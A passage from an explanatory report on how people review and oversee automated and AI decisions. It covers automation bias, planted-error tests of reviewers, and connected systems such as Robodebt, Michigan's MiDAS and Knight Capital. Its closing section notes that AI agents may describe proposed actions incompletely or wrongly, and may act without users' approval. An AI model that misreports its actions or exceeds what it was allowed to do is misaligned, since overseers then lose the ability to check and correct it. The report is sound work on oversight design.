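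Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the first kind in a 2023 experiment discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at about 82% and 46%, but they still misclassified more than half the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

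People also accept wrong advice because rejecting it is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The benefits agency would create the same problem if approving a flag took one click and cancelling it required a written explanation. It should ask for a short reason in both cases.

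Another remedy is to show reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, quotations from sources were a safer aid than the AI's conclusion. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a similar idea on court papers. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt, and a reviewer has to check that the creditor's documents support the claim. An AI assistant with citations made reviewers 5.3 percentage points more accurate and cut their time on each requirement by over 25%. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

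A citation helps because the reviewer can look it up. Reviewers often can't check explanations this way, which may be why studies of them disagree. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research: explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the benefits system explains a flag by saying that irregular hours raised the claimant's risk, the officer can't check that and may find it convincing. If it shows that the March payslip and the agency's record have different figures, the officer can compare them in seconds and discover the clerk's mistake.

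Other explanations are meant to make decisions fairer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that they did so in an experiment on parole decisions. Before an agency tests an explanation, it therefore needs to decide which mistake the explanation should help officers catch.

### Seeing the advice first

Advice can also affect officers who intend to think for themselves. The first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

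The obvious remedy is to make officers record a decision before they see the recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They had some participants decide first, made others wait for the advice, and let others see it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an agency that chooses a screen based on officers' preferences may pick one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

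Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not remove automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Participants first made an identification, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. The rate of automation bias, defined as switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. However, the cadets did not seem more willing to accept correct advice. The experiment covered only wrong advice that people followed, not problems that the AI failed to point out.

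Deciding first also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made every decision and then also had to check the computer. At the benefits agency, an officer who gives a claim a full half-hour check could read the recommendation afterwards in little extra time. An officer with only a few minutes would either skip the first decision or make one up.

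If the agency keeps the officer's first decision, the system's recommendation and the final decision, it can compare all three on the same claim. The first decisions may be slightly worse than an unaided officer's, since people may take less care when they know advice is coming.

Even good advice can change what a reviewer thinks the decision is about. Green and Chen (2020) warned in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a risk score may make officials pay more attention to risk and less to other goals. Green later cited experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight after seeing a score. Similarly, a flag for a suspected overpayment could make an officer focus on the amount rather than on who was at fault. The screen could prompt the officer to record who caused the overpayment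 before it shows the amount.

Such prompts become less effective over time. Factories used to make operators keep a log so that they would pay attention to their instruments, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer can likewise type "checked payslips" without looking at them properly. A question with a specific answer, such as the claimant's earnings in March, is harder to answer without opening the file, and the agency can check whether the answer is right.

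### Mistakes too rare to notice

Vigilance research found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge traces this research to Norman Mackworth's work published in 1950. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

Reading a benefits file is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to it directly. But the rarity of mistakes matters in both tasks. Suppose each officer checks 12 claims a day. If the system is wrong on 2% of them, the officer will see one mistake about every four days and otherwise confirm correct recommendations. If the officer instead gets the low-confidence claims, on which the system is wrong 40% of the time, they will see nearly five mistakes a day. Sending people the uncertain cases therefore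 gives them more mistakes to correct and a better reason to pay attention.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They write about AI agents, whose constant requests for approval make fatigue worse, but officers get tired too, like the radiologists whose accuracy fell over a single morning. They base their recommendation on research on attention and did not test how much rotation would help. Rotation is easy for an agency to try, because officers can alternate between reviewing flags, phoning claimants and deciding claims from scratch.

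### A budget for the officers' time

The four officers' 480 hours a month give them just under three minutes for each of the 10,000 claims. If the system decides the 6,000 claims on which it is most confident, the officers have just over seven minutes for each of the other 4,000, less than a quarter of the half hour they need. In seven minutes an officer can read the flag and look at a payslip or two, but can't wait for a claimant to find a letter from an employer.

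Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time and are less effective when they don't. The agency should therefore check 960 claims fully instead of giving each of the 4,000 about a quarter of the time a full check takes.

Some of those hours must be spent finding out whether the reviews work. The random check of high-confidence claims takes 100 hours a month, and a test of the officers might take another 20. That leaves 360 hours, or 720 full checks. If better evidence on screen saved a quarter of the officers' time, as it did for the reviewers of court papers, a check would take 22.5 minutes and they could do 960 again. They may not save as much time on benefits claims, because they spend much of it on phone calls.

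Rushed reviewers can also cancel out the gains from a better AI system. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main American food assistance programme. It assumes the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64%. If reviewers correct only 60%, the total drops to 48%, the same as if the AI flagged only 60%.

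In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors with either weaker reviewers or a weaker AI when reviewers relied on the AI's flags alone. When reviewers also carried out ordinary reviews, 24 reached it with the weaker reviewers and 25 with the weaker AI. The performance percentages used in the simulation are assumptions, not measurements of real reviewers. But the results show why an agency may gain more by improving human review than by spending its whole budget on a more accurate model.

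### Permission to disagree

A reviewer may notice a mistake and approve it anyway because disagreeing is risky. In Nevada's plan for unemployment claims, for example, only disagreeing with the AI would lead to an investigation.

Experiments can't easily reproduce this, because their participants don't risk displeasing a manager or losing a job. The evidence on authority is therefore weaker than the evidence on automation bias. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on accountability, the task and the interface. Green writes that the people who review individual decisions usually have little control over what causes an algorithm's errors.

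The benefits agency can still remove the obvious penalties for disagreeing with a flag. Officers should be able to cancel one without a manager's approval. If managers investigate disagreements, they should also investigate a random sample of agreements, so that an officer can't avoid scrutiny by approving everything. Managers should not reward officers for the amount of money they recover, since that discourages officers from cancelling debts.

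The agency should also look at what happens after an officer cancels a flag. If managers reinstate most of the cancelled flags without new evidence, the officers have no real authority, even if their job descriptions include it.

### Losing skill, and keeping it

Operators who watch a machine do their old job get less practice at it. Bainbridge saw that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. Some operators seem to have understood the danger. At one plant, they switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

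The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill.

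Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains why this does not prove that AI made the doctors worse. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and the patients differed between the periods. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

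The detection rate fell even though the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the adjustment could not account for everything that changed at the centres.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

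| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, so the AI did not clearly teach the less experienced doctors anything lasting. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. The data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

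The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill might return after doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to the benefits agency, because its officers would use the system every day, as the Polish doctors did. If the system failed, they would need their own skill that day and would have no time to recover it.

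Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, since they would rarely get to practise on real problems. The agency could start by hiding the recommendation on one claim in ten. At 720 checks a month, officers would decide 72 claims unaided. Because these claims are part of their ordinary work, the practice would take extra hours only if the recommendations normally save time. The agency should hide more recommendations if officers' unaided decisions get worse. New officers should decide many more claims unaided before they start relying on the system.

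### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The agency can measure how well its officers catch the system's mistakes by planting some in their ordinary work. It takes claims for which senior staff have already established the right answer and reverses the system's recommendation before giving them to officers. The software must reveal the test as soon as the officer decides or tries to contact the claimant. It then discards the false recommendation, so that no payment changes and no claimant gets a call about a debt they don't owe.

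Suppose the officers catch 130 of 200 planted errors. Their true catch rate is probably within 7 percentage points of 65%. At 40 planted errors a month, the test would take five months, at about 20 hours a month. Each of the four officers would see only 50 of the errors, so the margin of error for each officer's rate would be about 13 points. That is precise enough to identify an officer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank the four.

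A high catch rate can be misleading, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. The agency also has to measure how often officers reject correct recommendations. Let h be the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, f the share of right ones that they reject, and e the share of all recommendations that are wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

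e × h > (1 − e) × f, which means e > f ÷ (h + f)

If officers reject 65% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, their review reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than about 7% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.70). Suppose they review 1,000 claims on which the system is wrong 20% of the time. They correct 130 of its 200 mistakes and add 40, which reduces the total to 110. If the system is wrong on 2% of the claims, the same officers correct 13 of its 20 mistakes but add 49, which raises the total to 56.

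The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. If they are more obvious, the officers will seem better at catching errors than they are. Mistakes found on appeal make good examples, but they don't include the ones nobody contested, so the agency should also use some that senior staff found in random checks.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The agency can reduce this risk by telling officers in advance that it runs such tests, planting only a few errors, and revealing each one immediately. Officers then know that the system itself did not make the mistake. They also promptly learn whether they were right, which Allegheny's screeners never did.

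### Reading an override rate

Many organisations measure human review by how often people override the system. This number is easy to collect but means little on its own. The table compares two invented reviewers who each override 2% of 1,000 recommendations. The careful reviewer finds every mistake, while the careless one chooses what to override more or less at random.

| | Careful reviewer, AI 98% right | Careless reviewer, AI 80% right |
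|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes corrected | 20 | 4 |
| New mistakes | 0 | 16 |
| Mistakes left after review | 0 | 212 |

A manager who sees only the 2% can't tell these reviewers apart. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If overrides fall from 6% to 2% after a software update, the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading the files. The manager can use planted errors to find out which happened, because officers should still catch about the same share of them if only the system has changed.

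Green notes that several guidance documents treat very frequent agreement with a system's recommendations as a sign that a decision is really automated. Frequent agreement is a good reason to investigate, but the agreement rate would make a bad target. If managers required officers to override 10% of recommendations from a system that is right 98% of the time, at least four in five of those overrides would reject a correct recommendation.

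## Connecting outputs to other automated processes

Even careful review of flags protects claimants only if nothing happens to a claim before an officer opens it. If the benefits agency has each flag automatically trigger a letter and a deduction from the claimant's next payment, a wrong flag costs someone money before any officer has seen it, even though the system is no less accurate than before.

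Connections also have benefits. If the system approves a claim on Friday evening, the agency can pay it before the weekend, and nobody has to copy figures from one screen to another. Whether a connection is safe to run unattended depends on how often the output is wrong, what a wrong output triggers, and how soon someone can stop it.

### How errors travel

People correct absurd inputs without thinking about it. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank manager who questions a loan applicant about an implausible income. An automated system does this only if someone has programmed the check. Suppose an employer's payroll file loses its decimal points, so that a care worker's monthly wage of 1,450.00 becomes 145,000. An officer would see at once that the figure was wrong, but a connected system would calculate that she had never been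 entitled to benefits and demand full repayment. The agency can program a limit on plausible wages, but it can only program checks for errors that somebody has anticipated.

Small errors also add up along a chain. Suppose one program reads the payroll file, a second matches it to a claimant, a third calculates the overpayment, a fourth addresses the letter and a fifth sets the deduction. If each is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in 0.98⁵ of cases, or about 90%. Out of 10,000 claims, about 960 would contain at least one error, even though each program's supplier could truthfully report 98% accuracy. Independence is nearly the worst case, since the chain would still be right 90% of the time if no two errors ever fell on the same claim. If the errors always fell on the same claims, the chain would be right 98% of the time, but the same 200 people,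 perhaps those with two employers, would suffer all five errors.

A fault in connected software repeats on every case it fits, so it can affect many more cases than a careless officer, who makes mistakes only on their own. Caetano and colleagues cite a software update that Google sent to its Nest thermostats in January 2016. An error in the update reportedly drained the batteries of many devices, leaving their owners unable to turn on the heating in midwinter.

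The number of people such a fault reaches depends on how long it runs:

wrong actions = actions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone stops them

Suppose a faulty update makes 20% of the benefits system's outputs wrong. If officers handle 500 claims a day, they see 100 wrong outputs on the first day and can notice the pattern before anyone loses money. If the agency has connected the system to an overnight run of all 10,000 monthly claims, it sends 2,000 wrong letters before staff arrive in the morning. If it prints letters in batches of 200 and holds each batch until someone has checked a sample, the first batch contains 40 wrong letters, but none have been sent when the check takes place.

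The next process can also treat an estimate as a fact. The fraud model produces a probability of 0.8, but the payment program accepts only "overpaid" or "not overpaid", so the uncertainty is lost. The grounds for the estimate can be lost too. Caetano and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' use of potentially addictive drugs. According to a media report they cite, buying medicine for a chronically ill pet may affect the owner's score. A doctor who sees only the score can't tell whether the pet's medicine affected it. Credit scores raise a similar problem when lenders nearly always follow them, as in the German SCHUFA case.

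Once an output exists, other departments find uses for it. Caetano and colleagues call this domain creep, and mention Covid-19 models that researchers trained on data from one hospital or type of equipment and hoped to use elsewhere. At the benefits agency, a flag that is wrong one time in five may be good enough for choosing which files to open. If the housing office connects the same flag to its rent payments, a wrong flag could lead to an eviction. Staff may not think to test the model again because it hasn't changed.

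Finally, results can feed back into the data the system learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) explains mathematically how this happens when software decides where to send police. Officers record the crimes they find in the areas they patrol, and the software learns from those records and sends officers back to the same areas, whatever the true crime rate.

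The same loop can occur in a benefits system. Suppose shift workers and people with fixed hours are overpaid equally often, in 5% of claims. Past records show 60 overpayments among shift workers and 40 among the others, only because officers used to check more shift workers. If the system divides the next 1,000 checks in proportion to these totals, officers find 30 overpayments in 600 checks of shift workers and 20 in 400 checks of the others. The totals are now 90 and 60, which seems to confirm a difference that doesn't exist. If the system instead sends every check to the group with the higher total, the totals become 110 and 40 after the first 1,000 checks, and 160 and 40 after the next 1,000.

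Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by the public weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it, so tip-offs would not end the agency's loop either. Their remedy changes only the system's input data, so a police force can apply it to bought software without seeing how the software works. The agency could begin by dividing the number of overpayments found in each group by the number of checks made in that group, which gives 5% for both. This requires some checks in every group, which is another reason to use a random sample.

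### Robodebt

Official investigations have documented several of these mechanisms in three systems, none of which needed modern AI. The largest was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme said it ran on an extremely rigid set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

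The welfare department had compared its records with tax records for years. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a mismatch used to prompt an officer to read the file and contact the person. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide pay details. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, who worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that the new online system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

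Robodebt turned a mismatch in income records directly into a debt. Employers told the tax office what they had paid someone over a period of up to a year, but entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If the person did not answer the letter about the mismatch, or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result. The department then recovered the money through deductions from current benefits, debt collectors or tax refunds.

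Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the second half. If the employer gives the whole year as the period of work, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The person then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights while on benefits, although they reported everything correctly.

The department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people made contact after a letter, so the department could have expected to average the incomes of most of the rest. It fully launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. The system's designers had left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to keep people online. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on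 averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission as saying that this phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

Meers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made the decision. That is true only if a yearly average counts as information about a particular fortnight. The Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office for not pressing the department on whether averaging was lawful. The department later cited the Ombudsman's findings to defend the scheme.

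Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017, only four months after the full launch, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) imply that about four in five of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after the beginning of 2017. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned, but the government corrected only those cases and kept averaging other people's income.

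The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food or took their own lives. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. It also says that people who choose an individual assessment can expect payment from mid-2028. The government had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion, but The New Daily puts the scheme's cost above A$2.4 billion.

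### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency connected even more steps. Its MiDAS system operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and also reopened cases from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and describes the chain:

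1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's record and what an employer had reported, and flagged the claim.
2. It issued a questionnaire.
3. It recorded fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It also recorded fraud if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that they had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
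5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The process did not include a judgement of intent. Fraud means deliberately misleading the agency, and MiDAS could not distinguish deceit from a mistake. A consulting firm had recommended that the system only propose decisions and that an examiner review them. Even that design would have discouraged disagreement, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposal.

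One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 MiDAS placed a questionnaire in her online account, which she says she did not see. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud, because the system was designed to treat a failure to respond as proof of dishonesty. The agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting its emails, but she was no longer claiming benefits and had little reason to read them.

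The agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The complete review is the better source. The gap between the 85% and 44% error rates doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped, since they may have received different kinds of cases. Staff could also apply the same decision rules as the computer, which would explain why so many of their findings were wrong too.

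In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS may therefore have been useful for choosing claims for an officer to check. However, some of the supposed overpayments were false. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the findings that involved staff, and in 72% of those it had averaged wages over a whole quarter, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Australian government took the same shortcut.

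Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million, and a new state law forbade fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer detected. Bridge Michigan reports that the state also awarded a $78 million contract to replace the system.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of an error in its software for sending orders to stock exchanges. The regulator's account, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error back nine years.

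The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers, and in 2005 moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed a new program that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the program to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

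When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but nothing passed this information to the software that was sending them.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Managers then saw large numbers of shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading by removing the new program from the seven servers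 that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, limited its exposure and responded to incidents. In earlier reviews, Knight had confirmed that its existing controls worked as intended but had not considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. It had also missed a warning in October 2011, when staff left test data in a trading system over a weekend and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for others like it.

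### Conditions for an acceptable connection

Organisations still connect suspicions directly to penalties, as Uber did when it deactivated drivers' accounts. An agency that wants to connect an output to another automated process should be able to meet eight conditions, or explain what replaces any it can't meet.

| Condition | What the agency must know or have | What can take its place |
|---|---|---|
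| Known error rate | Results from random checks of live cases, for each type of case | Nothing, though a small cap makes a rough estimate acceptable at first |
| Reversible effects | A way to undo the action before it does harm | A very low error rate, where waiting is more dangerous than a mistake |
| Fast stopping | Less time from fault to stop than from fault to serious damage | Effects that the agency can still reverse later |
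| Caps and automatic stops | A limit that halts the process by itself | Nothing |
| A next process built for wrong inputs | A receiving program that can hold, question or reject an output | A person who checks between the two |
| A working appeal | A route that people find and use before they lose anything | Nothing, if the action can take something from a person |
| A named owner | One person with the authority and the duty to switch it off | Nothing |
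| Staff who can take over | Enough people with current skills | A safe default, such as repeating last month's payment |

Caps are essential because they limit the damage from faults nobody has predicted. A sensible cap depends on how many mistakes the organisation can correct. Redoing a batch of 200 claims would take 100 hours, or about four days of the officers' time. Redoing all 10,000 would take more than ten months, during which the officers would check no new claims.

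The agency also needs a rule for releasing a batch. Officers could check 20 of the 200 claims and hold the batch if at least two are wrong. If the true error rate has jumped to 20%, this rule catches the fault about 93% of the time. At a normal rate of 2%, it raises a false alarm about 6% of the time. Each check takes ten hours, so the officers don't have time to check all 50 batches in a month. They could check the first batch after every software update or change in the law and rely on automatic limits for the rest.

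Detecting a fault is of little use if nobody stops it. Knight's managers watched the problem grow, and the Australian government had ample evidence of its own error for almost three years. The table therefore lists fast stopping as the condition, and a named owner is essential. Courts may not hold anyone responsible afterwards. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the Michigan agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Caetano and colleagues note that errors in Australian banks' automated systems lasted a long time when no accountable person noticed them or took adequate action. The owner should also approve every new use of an output, so that the housing office can't start using the fraud flag without permission.

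An appeals process works only if people learn of a decision in time to contest it. In Michigan, claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings, yet the agency later reversed roughly 70% of those that nobody had appealed. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal. Caetano and colleagues recommend letting people contest a decision before it affects them. They describe a motorist fined because a camera mistook the text on someone else's T-shirt for the motorist's number plate. The notice included the photographs, so one phone call was enough to cancel the fine before payment. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the welfare agency generally not recover a debt while someone is disputing it. An agency must also act on what appeals reveal about other cases, which the Australian department failed to do.

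Being able to reverse an automated action can partly make up for being slow to stop it, and vice versa. If a benefits system wrongly sends a letter asking for a payslip, staff can take a week to correct it, because the claimant has lost only some time and peace of mind. A wrong share trade takes effect at once, so the system needs a stop that works in seconds. Nobody can interrupt or undo an airbag's firing, but it is still acceptable because manufacturers can test airbags thoroughly and a delay would defeat their purpose. Few decisions about benefits are that urgent, and almost none of the urgent ones involve taking money away.

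### One connection that passes and one that fails

Suppose the agency automatically continues payment on the 5,000 claims a month that the system approves with high confidence. Random checks show that 98% of these approvals are correct. The payment run halts if the total differs from last month's by more than 10%, or if any single payment is more than double what that person usually gets. When the run halts, the finance office pays everyone last month's amount, so the agency doesn't need enough staff to process 5,000 claims by hand. Claimants can report an underpayment by telephone, and the head of the benefits service is the named owner.

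This connection passes only if the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes. The agency will still overpay about 100 people a month, and later demanding that money back from people who reported their income correctly would only postpone the harm.

Suppose the agency automatically sends a letter for each of 2,000 flags a month, then takes a deduction from anyone who hasn't replied after 14 days. One flag in five is wrong, so 400 letters go to people who owe nothing. If only 40% reply, as in the Australian pilots, 240 people a month lose money they don't owe. A cap would reduce that number but would not protect the people who fall within it. A more accurate model would also help, but the main fault is that the second program treats a missing reply as an admission of debt.

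The agency can keep the first link and replace the second. It can send the letter automatically, with the figures that led to the flag, and have an officer phone the people who don't reply. At ten minutes each, 1,200 calls would take 200 of the officers' 480 hours. The agency might then decide to flag fewer claims, which would be a better use of the officers' time than repairing hundreds of wrong deductions.

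### Switching on in stages

Even a connection that meets the conditions on paper should start small. At first, the system decides which claims to pay and how much, but the agency only stores these results and keeps paying claims through its existing process. After a month, staff compare the results with what the agency actually paid and have any differences investigated. This can expose a misread payroll file or a calculation error, but not how people will react, because nobody receives a letter about the system's decisions.

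The agency then connects a small random share, say 250 of the 5,000 claims, and officers check every one, which takes 125 hours. If they find no serious errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, where n is the number of claims checked. Here that is 1.2%, so there could still be up to 60 serious errors a month at full scale. The agency can then widen the connection to a quarter of the claims and later to all of them, but it should keep the caps in place throughout.

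Each stage needs a standard that the agency sets beforehand and a real possibility of failing it. Australia ran pilots and a limited release to about 1,000 people, then began sending 20,000 letters a week without solving the known problems. Knight installed its new program on a few servers at a time over several days, but the program handled its first real orders on all the servers on the same morning, so the gradual installation gave Knight no chance to learn from a small failure.

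### Switching back

The agency should also decide in advance what will make it disconnect the system, and for which cases. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis on freeways and city streets, and several drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. The cars may crash far less often than human drivers on average and still be unable to handle a closed freeway.

The company can take its cars off freeways without stopping the whole service, and it should do so before a regulator has to order it. Similarly, when the rules on rent change, the benefits agency could stop automatic payments only for claimants with lodgers, provided it has built the connection so that it can separate those claimants from the rest.

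When something goes wrong, the owner should cut the connection before looking for the cause. The system can keep producing outputs for engineers to study, as long as nothing acts on them. Knight looked for the cause first, and its attempt to return to the old software made the losses worse. An organisation should rehearse switching back to the older version, including on the day after an update, when that version may no longer work with the programs around it.

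Switching off an automated decision system doesn't stop other processes from acting on the outputs they have already received. Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but it continued to collect money from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. MiDAS had recorded fraud against her after sending a questionnaire to her old address. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages, and later signed a court settlement admitting fraud, but the agency had been taking her tax refunds and wages since 2014 based on an automatic finding. When the agency switches off automatic findings, it also has to stop the unsent letters, scheduled deductions and debt collection that resulted from them, so it needs a record of every process that has received an output.

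## Deciding what an AI agent may do without approval

The benefits agency can list every process its overpayment system sets off, because its own staff built the connections. An AI agent makes new connections as it works by choosing which tools to use and in what order. Suppose an officer asks an agent to sort out the care worker's claim. The agent might open her payslips, correct the wrong figure for March, recalculate the debt, write to her and change her next payment. The agency has to decide which of these steps need a person's approval.

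Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Anyone who approves every action therefore has to judge many choices that the agent made.

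The person approving an agent's actions is usually also the one who wants the task finished. An officer who needs a claim cleared before lunch has a reason to keep approving, because every refusal delays the work.

That officer may also depend on the agent's description of the proposed action, which can be incomplete or wrong. Even the exact command may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a file called setup.py. Approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking.

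### What people do when an agent asks

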